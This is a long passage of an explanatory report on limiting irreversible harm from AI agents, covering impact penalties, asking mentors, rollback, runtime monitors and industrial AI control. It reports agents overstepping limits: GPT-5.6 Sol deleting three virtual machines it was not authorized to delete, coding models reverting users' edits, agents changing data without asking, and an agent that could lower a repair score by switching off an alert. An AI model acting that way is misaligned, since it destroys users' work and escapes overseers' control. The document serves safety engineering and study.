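One remedy is to have the agent consider several models of the device. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to a model in which the relay is sturdy and 10% to one in which a fault makes half of all probes fail. The estimated risk is then 5%, and a λ above 6 prevents the probe. This works only if someone included a faulty relay among the models. The agent should also calculate the penalty within each model before averaging. Otherwise, if one model predicts an action will destroy an option and another predicts it will create one, the average forecast may show no change.

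Worst-case planning uses the most pessimistic model consistent with the data. The US laboratories had one failure in 38, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%. An agent that assumes 14% needs a λ of only about 2.1 to leave the relay alone, compared with 11.4 at the observed rate.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) applies worst-case planning to agents that use tools. Engineers describe the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, and the method uses logs of past work to find a range of plausible models. From these models, the method calculates an upper limit on the probability that an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, happens before the task ends. The limit holds, at a chosen level of confidence, for every agent that works behind the method's filter. The researchers built one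 filter from a scripted agent's logs and tested it with that agent and three language models.

The method's main weakness for fragile equipment is that it depends on which facts engineers list. If no engineer lists the relay's firmware version, the calculation can't take it into account. Pessimism is also a problem when an agent has little data, because the agent can rule out almost nothing and may have to treat every action as dangerous.

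Agents can also learn to predict the effects of their actions. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested planners that simulate each possible action three steps ahead, discard those that look unsafe, and defer if none are left. The tests used small artificial systems whose true consequences were known. A planner that assumed its actions changed nothing violated the safety limit in 27 to 39% of episodes, depending on the system. A planner that knew the true equations still violated it in 4 to 16%, because its observations were noisy. The best learned model closed about 75% of this gap in systems with 10 variables and 59% in systems with 20.

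That model learned from 10,000 steps of data, and in about half of them the experimenter set a variable to a random value, which nobody would allow on a working plant. Giving the model a correct map of which variables affect which made it only slightly safer, so better diagrams of a plant might not help much. Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim that the method reduced violations 36-fold, because that test mainly measured something else.

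A good simulator helps only if the agent runs it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave language-model agents the option of simulating an action before taking it. Many tended not to, even when simulation improved their foresight, and larger or more capable models were less likely to use it.

### Learning from people and asking them

People can teach an agent which side effects they mind. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that learns a penalty from feedback. The agent puts its task first and reduces side effects only within a "slack," an allowed loss of task performance. In the relay example, listening lowers reward by 0.3. That exceeds a slack of 0.2, so the agent would have to probe even if it knew the risk.

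Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent treat a high penalty as a signal to ask its designer for guidance. This is sensible when the agent expects to do damage, but an agent that wrongly expects none will calculate a penalty of zero and won't ask.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when asking can work. Their agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. They assume that a lesson from one situation remains nearly as safe in a similar one:

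|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and ‖x − x′‖ measures how different two situations are. The constant L limits how quickly a lesson becomes unreliable as situations differ more. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with this assumption alone, an agent must in general either ask the mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. If the mentor's behavior is also simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its total risk approaches the mentor's.

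*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also do their task well, in a world with irreversible errors and no resets. It may be the first proof that such an agent can perform well while becoming self-sufficient. But learning can be extremely slow. If n features describe a situation, the guaranteed upper bound on the agent's average shortfall per step shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about 4 million times as many with ten. This is a worst case, and real agents might learn faster.

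The similarity assumption holds poorly for fragile equipment. The protective relay locked up when it was scanned, but two much older devices running the same operating system did not. The agent also learns to be only about as safe as its mentor. If it had asked the person who ordered the inventory at the chip plant, that person would probably have approved the ping sweep.

Language-model agents often act without asking, even when the ambiguity in a request is visible. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and told them to ask if a request was ambiguous. In one task, the user wanted to forward an email, but two emails from the same sender had the same subject. The models made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, ranging from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate was 11% when the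 ambiguous item stood alone and 76% when it belonged to a thread or series, where a wrong guess on a live system is likely to spread to linked items.

Models do better when their developers name the actions that need confirmation. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives the Sol version scores of 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes messages. But developers are unlikely to list a network query as a high-stakes action. They can't list every action, because an agent that asks about every step does little work. OpenAI also tests for unnecessary confirmation requests, which it treats as a way of avoiding the task.

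### When doing nothing causes the harm

Suppose an agent supervises the cooling of a chemical reactor, and a temperature alarm goes off. Opening a backup valve now will certainly save the reactor. If the agent does nothing, the reactor has only a 10% chance of surviving. Two auxiliary goals depend on it, each worth 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty for opening the valve is

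Penalty = |1 − 0.1| + |1 − 0.1| = 1.8

Scale = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

Penalty / Scale = 9

Doing nothing has no penalty. At λ = 3, about the weight that protected the relay, opening the valve reduces the reward by 27 points. If the task reward for saving the reactor is less than 27 points, the agent ignores the alarm.

A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the rescue. But its baseline for every response would be a reactor that is probably lost, so a clumsy response that wrecked half the equipment might also go unpenalized. Using the starting state as the baseline is no safer when the trouble has already begun. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver.

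They consider having experts design a safe default for each system, but warn that this takes a long time and isn't always possible. They think impact penalties can't be used for continuous control until this problem is solved. A plant's written alarm procedures might serve as the default, but they would cover only the alarms their writers foresaw.

The problem also affects newer methods. Overman and Bayati's guarantee depends on the assumption that the default action never does harm. In *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested robot planners among pedestrians from recorded video. One planner stopped the robot when it could find no safe path, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it. People in a recording can't step aside, so the test exaggerates this danger. But some real hazards, such as an overheating reactor, also continue when the agent stops.

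### Delayed and combined effects

To account for delayed harm, the usual method simulates what happens if the agent takes one action and then does nothing. This can exaggerate the harm of an ordinary job. Suppose an agent stops a pump for a minute so a technician can clean a filter. In the simulation, the agent never restarts the pump, so the penalty covers a permanent stoppage. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent intends to do next instead. But the penalty would then be too low if the agent wrongly expected the pump to restart.

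The simulation also has to run long enough. The developer who received a $2,400 cloud bill had noticed nothing wrong for six months. A simulation of the first day would have shown a cost of about $12.

Longer simulations are harder to interpret, because even a harmless action may eventually change many details of a busy system. Lindner and colleagues point out that a high penalty weight λ then stops the agent from doing anything, while a low λ may allow serious damage. They knew of no working penalty, as of 2021, based on one proposed solution, which is to compare the probabilities of outcomes rather than two specific futures.

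Several agents can also do harm together even when each stays within its own limit. In Rapid7's semi-fictional story, an infusion pump began to have problems at around seven simultaneous checks, so the team set a limit of five. If two agents each run four checks at once, both respect the limit, but the pump receives eight.

With three such agents, the inaction baseline stops working too. The pump receives twelve checks and fails. If any one agent did nothing, the pump would still receive eight and fail, so all three penalties are zero. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) has each agent predict how its neighbors will move and limits each agent's average loss. This limit works for collisions that each agent can predict, but it doesn't cap the total load on a shared device.

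### Large changes and bad changes

Changing λ, the weight on the impact penalty, doesn't help in the chemical plant described by Lindner and colleagues. If the penalty is per kilogram of waste, releasing a little poison is penalized less than releasing a lot of oxygen at every λ above zero, and a very high λ only shuts the plant down. The same penalty would also discourage the agent from capturing carbon dioxide, even if doing so added no cost, because that changes the environment too.

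The size of a change is just as poor a guide to harm on a computer network. Lowering one alarm limit on a patient monitor may alter a few bytes, while a routine backup copies many gigabytes. A designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, such as working alarms, but that requires a list of what matters, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Choosing and adjusting λ

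Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very narrow. Suppose the agent in the relay example also has to restart a service, which earns a reward of 1 and reduces its ability to achieve its auxiliary goals by 30%. It will restart the service only if λ is below about 3.3, and it will also probe the relay if λ is below 3. A designer who keeps halving λ from 8 will skip from 4, where the agent won't restart the service, to 2, where it also probes the relay.

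Overman and Bayati instead adjust λ during the work, adding η × (ℓ − α) after each action, so that λ rises after harm and falls slightly after a harmless action. Their rule comes from conformal decision theory. (Lekeufack and colleagues mostly write it with the opposite sign, so that a lower λ is safer.) Adding up the changes over T actions gives

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (η × T)

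If λ can't rise forever, the last term shrinks as T grows, and the average loss settles at or below α. The theory therefore assumes that the agent becomes safe at some high enough λ.

The formula limits the rate of harm, but not the number of harmful actions. Suppose α is 5%, η is 0.1, λ starts at 0, and the agent is safe once λ reaches 3:

| Actions | Harmful actions the guarantee allows | Share |
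|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 81 | 8.1% |
| 10,000 | 531 | 5.3% |

This approach suits work in which each failure does little harm. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot that picks items off a conveyor belt and adjusts the belt's speed, with a target of at most 5% failed grasps. The robot met the target and still picked up many items. Dropping an item matters little in this task, and another one soon arrives.

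The average was less useful when the robot moved among pedestrians. The robot was supposed to keep an average distance of at least 2 meters from the nearest person. When λ adjusted slowly, it averaged 3.3 meters but still hit someone. A planner that ignored people altogether averaged 4.1 meters and also had a collision. Faster adjustment prevented collisions, but these results come from only one recorded scene.

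For irreversible harm, the total risk matters more than the average. If each action has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 actions without one is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of averaging them. Keeping the total risk at 1% over 1,000 actions would require a risk of about 0.001% per action. Setting α to zero doesn't achieve this, because although λ then never falls, it still rises only after the first loss.

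Late feedback makes this problem worse because λ keeps falling until the feedback arrives. Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of at most D actions adds only about D/T to the limit on average loss. But an agent could take many thousands of actions in 81 days, which is how long it took the police to learn of Claude's false tip.

Adjusting λ also doesn't help if nobody can tell a dangerous probe from the default action. Overman and Bayati's proof requires every action other than the default to receive some penalty. The probe may receive none, in which case λ can rise after every failure without preventing the next one.

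### What developers use for language models

Language-model agents rarely have the value functions that the original formulas use to estimate how well an agent could achieve each auxiliary goal. Developers can still compare each action with a cautious default and weigh the difference against the benefit, as Overman and Bayati do with their overseers' scores.

AI companies have also trained models to avoid particular kinds of damage. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During training, the company therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model if it didn't revert them. Whether a model reverts edits is much easier to measure than its impact in general, but this kind of training covers only one type of damage at a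 time, and the designer has to think of each type.

OpenAI later trained GPT-5.6 to preserve users' changes without needing extra warnings in its instructions. In a deliberately difficult test, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting users' data in 83% of cases, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Each model both avoided overwriting data and completed the task correctly in only 44% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore avoided overwriting data but got the task wrong in 39% of cases, so the avoidance score alone overstates how well it performed.

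This training did not prevent similar damage elsewhere. An OpenAI user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. OpenAI says such behavior was rare, though more common than with GPT-5.5.

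OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic tests. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

Some researchers now measure whether the user authorized a change, rather than how large it was. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent completes a harmless task but causes damage along the way, and warns that the apparent success may keep users from noticing the damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* lists the permitted changes for each task and counts any other change as a violation. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

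An authorization list avoids confusing large changes with bad ones, and it needs neither a value function nor a penalty weight λ. But the benchmark counts only changes made by successful write operations and ignores reads, so it would record no side effects from a network scan that silenced a protective relay.

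## Limiting, watching and undoing an action

An agent that expects no harm calculates no penalty, but a limit on what it can do works whatever it expects. If its account can reach only one spare controller, a badly formed query can stop only that controller. Engineers combine limits like this with checks during the work and a way back if something goes wrong. For an agent that has to change a setting on 200 controllers, the procedure might be:

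1. Fix which controllers the agent may contact and which operations it may perform, and block everything else.
2. Rehearse the change on a copy, and rehearse reversing it.
3. Record how the live controllers normally behave, and decide how large a deviation will end the work.
4. Change one controller, slowly.
5. Compare its behavior with the record.
6. If it has deviated too far, stop and restore the old setting.
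7. If it hasn't, wait for any delayed effects to appear, then move on to a larger group.

Something other than the agent must enforce step 1, since an instruction alone did not protect the Replit database. The record in step 3 must exist before the work starts. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a controller that takes 12 milliseconds per cycle has slowed down or always ran at that speed.

### Checks before, during and after an action

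Helms and colleagues followed much of this procedure when they scanned devices at three US national laboratories. At the Pacific Northwest laboratory, the staff first supplied the newer electrical devices with a known voltage and current. They reset the energy readings and counters to zero, cleared the event logs and started recording the network traffic.

During each scan, the staff confirmed that measurements kept arriving. They also triggered the breaker function, both over the network and from the front panel, to see whether the devices could still protect the grid. After the scan, they triggered it again, read the event logs and compared the counters. The devices had all been counting signals from the same meter, so a mismatch in their totals can reveal a device that paused for a few seconds and then recovered, which a ping after the scan would miss.

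Staff at Idaho and Livermore chose several measurements from each device and decided beforehand how far each could deviate before it counted as an anomaly. Even with such limits, chance variation can trigger false alarms. Suppose an agent monitors 20 measurements once a minute for an hour and stops if any of them is more than three standard deviations from its average. If the readings vary independently and follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of the 1,200 readings will cross the limit by chance, causing about three false alarms an hour. Requiring two abnormal readings in a row would remove nearly all of them, but it would also delay every justified stop.

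An agent can't use some of the laboratories' checks on a live system, such as tripping a working grid's breaker to test it. The agent would have to rely on measurements, logs and the timing of messages, so it should probably stop at a milder sign of trouble than a laboratory would. The mildest harm on the study's scale is a brief loss of communication that leaves the process running. If this happens on a live system, the agent should end its work, because the next disturbance may be worse.

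### What each limit prevents

| Limit | Harm it bounds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Wrong settings and deleted data | A query crashes the device, or opening a link changes a record |
| Rate cap | Overload, and the number of units damaged before anyone notices | One bad message is enough, or several agents share the device |
| Allowed range | Extreme set points | Two permitted values are dangerous together, or a sensor is wrong |
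| Staged rollout | The number of units lost to a shared fault | The fault is rare or slow, or the first units differ from the rest |
| Automatic stop | How long the harm continues | It comes too late, or stopping is itself harmful |

Allowed ranges protect less than they seem to because people usually set them for each value separately. It may be safe to run a pump at full speed and safe to close its outlet valve, but running the pump with the valve closed can damage the pump.

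A rate cap is most useful together with monitoring. The number of units an agent affects before it stops is roughly

units affected = rate × (time to notice + time to stop)

If an agent changes 20 controllers a minute and takes five minutes to notice a failure, it will have changed another 100 by then. At one controller every ten minutes, it would notice the failure before changing the next one.

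Staging works best when a fault affects every copy of a device, as Rapid7's query did with the vulnerable Beckhoff controllers. Changing one controller first then reveals the fault after a single failure. If the fault strikes only 5% of controllers at random, a trial on one will miss it 95% of the time, and a trial on ten will miss it 60% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires a trial on 59 controllers, which is more than a quarter of the controllers in a plant with 200.

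### Stops that come too late or halfway

An automatic stop prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm

Suppose an agent's mistake leaves a valve open, and the tank will overflow in 10 minutes. The agent reads the level every five minutes, waits for two abnormal readings to avoid a false alarm, and then needs one minute to close the valve. In the worst case, the mistake happens just after a reading, so the valve closes after 11 minutes, by which time the tank has overflowed. Reading the level every minute would reduce the worst case to three minutes.

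Some harm continues after an action stops. A hot reactor may keep heating up after its feed stops, and a request an agent has already sent may take effect later, as the delayed requests did in Li's tests.

Stopping an agent can also leave a job half finished. If the agent is stopped during a firmware update, the controller may be left with no working firmware. If it opens a drain and is stopped before closing it, the tank keeps emptying.

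Whoever plans the job needs to decide, for each step, what should happen if the agent has to stop there. It is usually safest to close a drain that the agent has opened, but it may be safer to finish a firmware update that is halfway through. A stop button that only cuts the agent's connection does the same thing at every step, so another controller or a person has to carry out the planned response.

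### Safety systems that act whatever the controller does

Plants with dangerous processes usually rely on a separate safety system, rather than the control system, to prevent a disaster. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers. If the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed limit, it shuts off the feed, whatever the controller is commanding. Many vessels also have a relief valve that opens mechanically under pressure, without software.

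The benefit comes from multiplying two small probabilities. Suppose the controller lets the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails one time in 100 when needed. If these failures are independent, both happen together about once in 1,000 years. But suppose that 5% of the controller's failures also disable the safety system, perhaps because both use the same faulty sensor. The rate of unprotected failures is then

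0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.006 per year

or about once in 170 years. A small overlap removes most of the protection.

Two accidents that NIST describes show why alarms and safety systems should be independent of the systems they monitor. In the NASA oven fire, one reboot disrupted both the oven's control and its alarm. At the Hatch nuclear plant, the safety systems relied on data that an update had reset, so they shut the plant down for no physical reason.

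An AI agent can weaken this protection without changing the safety system. For example, an agent might save energy by running the process so close to its limits that the safety system has to step in ten times a year instead of once in ten years. With the same one-in-100 failure rate, that would lead to an accident about every ten years. The agent therefore needs its own, tighter limits, and engineers should treat each intervention by the safety system as a failure of the agent. The agent should also have no way to change or bypass the safety system.

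Safety systems protect people and major equipment, but often not the product. A system designed to prevent a fire would not have saved the wafers at the chip plant. Most office software has no such systems.

### How Google let AI control its cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centers. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the companies let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and picks the most efficient action that satisfies its safety limits (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

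Eight mechanisms keep it within bounds:

| When they apply | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Before an action | The system discards actions it has low confidence in. Its software in the cloud checks the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checks it against its own. |
| During operation | Monitoring looks for breaches of the limits, and the cloud and the data center stay in constant contact. |
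| When something goes wrong | Control switches automatically to a neutral state, and the handover is gradual. The ordinary rule-based controls take over, and an operator can override the AI at any time. |

The designers also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, even though this meant smaller savings. The narrower range probably makes the handover to the rule-based controls safer, because they take over equipment in a condition they can manage.

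The fallback also provides the safe default that impact penalties lack in continuous control. If the AI stops, the old controller runs the cooling, as it did for years. This works only while somebody maintains the old controller and operators still know how to use it.

Gamble and Gao report that savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% over nine months. They compared the system with the data centers' past performance, so other changes could have contributed. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that an earlier figure, a 40% reduction with the 2016 recommendations, drew criticism for its lack of reproducibility.

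### Trials in two commercial buildings

Later trials had a better comparison. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar algorithm for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The AI and the existing rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building, and kept to the comfort limits about as often as the rule-based controller.

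The AI had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on what the sensors should read afterwards. It could guarantee the limits on actions by never choosing a forbidden one. It had to predict the sensor readings, so ten neural networks each made a forecast, and the AI allowed an action only if

average forecast + spread of the forecasts ≤ limit

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. If the networks forecast an average of 44.5°F with a spread of 0.3°F, the AI may take the action. If the spread is 0.8°F, the AI must not take it, because 44.5 + 0.8 is more than 45.

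This makes the AI more careful when its networks disagree, but the networks can also agree and be wrong. Early versions of the model almost completely ignored the proposed action. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so its records showed little about what changing them would do. The forecasts still fitted those records well. Luo and colleagues noticed the problem only when they varied one action at a time and compared the forecasts with what cooling engineers expected. An agent that learned from years of smooth operation in a plant could make the same mistake.

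Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action, and some were so tight that the old controller broke them too. Whenever the AI had no permitted action or broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, control returned automatically to the old controller. An operator then had to flip a switch before the AI could resume. This prevents the AI from repeatedly taking back control while the original fault is still there.

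One of the AI's improvements shows how much a temperature limit depends on accurate sensors. The sensor in a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which saved energy and kept the pipe at exactly 45°F, within the rules. But if the main pipe's sensor had been the faulty one, the same behavior would have pushed the real temperature past the limit without triggering an alarm.

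*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% in a production data center in 2025, but *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms. The latter also describes a controller that learned to imitate existing practice and then had its unsafe actions corrected. It caused far fewer temperature violations than a controller that only had safety built into its reward. For cooling at least, correcting unsafe actions seems to work better than penalizing them.

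An agent that controls cooling also has time to correct its mistakes, because water and buildings warm up slowly. A decision every five minutes is fast enough, and an hour of uncomfortable offices does no lasting damage. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent could safely control a process that becomes dangerous within seconds.

### AI control at a gas plant

A newer deployment involves a more dangerous process. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that several AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. These agents use reinforcement learning and are not language models. The company first trained and evaluated them on a simulator. It then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would stay in place, and extended the agents' control in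 three phases.

Early results show 10–15% less use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gas. Power use fell by about 5%, and operators had to step in less often. These figures come from the supplier's announcement, and the evaluation is still going on. The announcement doesn't include how often the agents broke a limit or handed back control, which would be better evidence of safety than the savings.

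*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a similar path with two more steps between the simulator and live control. The agent first runs on real hardware outside production. It then runs in "shadow mode," where it makes decisions from live data, but the software only records them for comparison with the existing controller's decisions. Shadow mode is safe and can reveal bad decisions, but it can't show how the equipment would respond, so the first live action is still a test.

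### Undoing changes in software

Software agents can often reverse an action, which a chemical plant usually can't. There are four common ways to preview or reverse a change:

- A **preview**, or dry run, lists what a command would change without changing it. It doesn't cover effects on other systems, and the data may change before the real run.
- A **snapshot** is a saved copy of the earlier state. Restoring it also removes everything that other people have done since.
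- A **transaction** groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. It normally works only within one database.
- A **compensating action** counteracts an earlier one, as a refund counteracts a charge. It leaves traces and can itself fail.

Long jobs that involve several systems often use the saga pattern, in which every step has a compensating action. Suppose an agent reserves an item, charges the customer and emails a confirmation. If the charge fails, the agent releases the item. If the agent had sent the email first, it could only correct it with an apology. The agent should therefore save the steps it can't undo for last.

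*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions beforehand by whether an agent can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorization for the last group. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) would give each task an identifier, which every file, database and web service would record with the task's changes. To cancel the task, the software would restore earlier versions where they exist and use compensating actions elsewhere. It would also have to preserve other agents' work, which is difficult if two agents have changed the same record.

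### STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of language-model agents that repair cloud services. Its main safety rule is that a failed repair must not leave the service worse than before. The system measures how bad things are with a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service promises + w₃ × unhealthy machines

Before a repair, the system records the current state. The agent may then run at most 20 commands. The repair stands if the severity afterwards is no higher than before, with a complete outage counted as infinitely severe. Otherwise, a separate undo agent undoes the changes, starting with the most recent.

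The severity may rise temporarily. In one example, taking a machine out of service and moving its work elsewhere raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so the change is kept. In another, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and undoing the change brings it back to 15.

Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between repairs never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To support undo, the system rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

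The researchers tested the system with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Retry with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| No retry | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

The best competing agent solved six. Without undo, each new attempt started from the damage left by the last one. Retrying this way took 19 more minutes per problem than a single attempt and solved only one more problem. Undo therefore made the agent more useful as well as safer, though 13 problems is a small sample.

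The system solved 9 of 18 problems on a second benchmark, ITBench, but this result is less impressive than it looks. In eight problems, the injected fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected component. A real configuration error or hardware defect would usually persist after a restart.

The guarantee also doesn't cover harm during a repair. While the severity is at 30, customers can't use the service, even if the undo agent restores it a few minutes later. And the rule protects only what the severity score includes. If a repair deletes data without triggering an alert, the score doesn't change and the repair isn't undone. An agent could also lower the score by switching off an alert.

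### How well recovery works in 2026

Newer systems can undo local changes quickly. *Cordon* (2026), which adds transactions to tool-using agents, rolled back failed work in a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. The trials replayed fixed sequences of actions without a language model and checked for leftover changes to files, so they didn't test whether an agent notices when it needs to roll back.

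Recovery is harder when the change is on someone else's server. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UndoBench* with pairs of office tasks that were identical except that, in one of them, a change took effect but its confirmation was lost. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of the normal tasks, but they recovered from the lost confirmation in only 46.7% of the pairs where they had completed the normal task.

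One of the recovery methods kept a journal of the agent's requests. It recovered in 43.9% of cases, hardly better than simply trying again (42.8%). The method could not check what the server had done in response to those requests, and it had no compensating actions. In further tests, faults that struck before a change began caused no duplicates, but all three recovery methods performed very badly when a fault interrupted a change partway through.

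Better models and better services both help. In Li's tests, software that automatically retried failed requests lowered the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. The share rose to 99% when every service accepted idempotency keys and the software always attached one.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviewed 50 systems for running AI agents and found 128 public reports of people using a recovery feature in real work. Recovery was full in only 19 of these reports, partial in 54 and unsuccessful in 45. Rollback fully recovered the work in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved checkpoint did so in one of 27. Logs did better, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they let people find out what had happened and repair it themselves.

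The reports don't show how often these features fail, because most are complaints on GitHub, and few people file one when undo works. But they do show where the features fall short. An Aider user who undid the agent's bad edit also lost their own unsaved changes. In Kilo Code, undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of the agents it had delegated work to. A Gemini CLI user chose "always allow" for a stuck installation, and the agent then ran a command that deleted files across their home folders.

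None of the 38 systems in practical use offered compensating actions for an agent's changes to outside services. Three of the 12 research systems had tested such actions, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone using them in real work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined and reversing outside effects was even rarer.

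### What undo cannot reach

| What happened | What someone can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A tank overflowed | The valve position and the set point | The spilled material, and any injuries or pollution |
| An infusion pump missed a dose | The pump's program | The time the patient went without the drug |
| An agent sent a message | The draft, or a correction | Whatever the recipients learned or did |
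| An agent deleted a backup | The backup schedule | The lost data, unless another copy exists |

In each row, the harm can continue after the computer is back in its earlier state. Compensating can also make things worse. Giving a patient a double dose to make up for a missed one may be more dangerous than missing the dose, so a clinician has to decide what to do.

Some of these actions become reversible if the software delays them. An email system can hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, and a storage system can keep deleted files for 30 days. The delay has to be longer than it usually takes someone to notice a mistake. For the false police tip, the software would have had to hold the form for nearly three months.

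Backups need more protection than other files because recovering anything else may depend on them. PocketOS reportedly lost its backups along with its database. To avoid this, a company can keep at least one copy under an account the agent can't use, and regularly restore from that copy to check that it works.

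## Rules for testing live systems and for using AI in them

The consultants who locked up the gas utility's control system had permission to test only the corporate network. To avoid such mistakes, security testers and their clients usually agree on a document called the rules of engagement before testing starts. It lists which systems the testers may touch, what methods they may use, when they may work and whom they must call if something breaks. Government standards recommend or legally require some of these terms, but they were written mostly for human testers.

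### Control systems and the power grid

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) lets each organization decide, based on the risk, whether to scan actively, monitor passively or compare its inventory with lists of known flaws. An organization that scans may need to take production offline first. It should wait for a planned outage whenever possible and try the scanner on an offline system beforehand. Anyone who scans a neighboring office network must take extra care not to scan the control network by mistake.

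Under the guide, assessors need experience with OT and must understand the health, safety and environmental risks of the particular facility. The team should also include operators. NIST's general security rules require independent penetration testers for the most critical systems, but Stouffer and colleagues drop this requirement for OT because a plant may not find independent testers with the right skills. Private companies can follow the guide voluntarily.

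The rules for the North American power grid are mandatory. CIP-010, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), covers configuration changes and vulnerability assessments. Under version 4, power companies must assess their high- and medium-impact systems at least once every 15 months. The assessment can be on paper, with staff reviewing records and settings, or active, with staff using tools to query the systems.

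High-impact systems also need an active assessment at least every 36 months, where technically feasible. The company can do this in a test environment or in production, but in production it must minimize adverse effects. If it uses a test environment, it must document how that environment differs from production. With few exceptions, it must also actively assess a new device before adding it to a high-impact system, while nothing depends on the device yet.

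The standard requires active testing mainly on the systems it is least likely to break. High-impact systems belong to major control centers, which run largely on ordinary computers. Substations, which contain relays like the one that failed in the US laboratories' tests, mostly fall into lower categories, for which a paper assessment is enough.

FERC, the US energy regulator, approved a newer version, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, in March 2026. It is one of 11 standards approved in FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), mainly to accommodate virtual machines. It will take effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) counts CIP-010 among the standards with the most significant changes for daily operations.

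### Hospital devices

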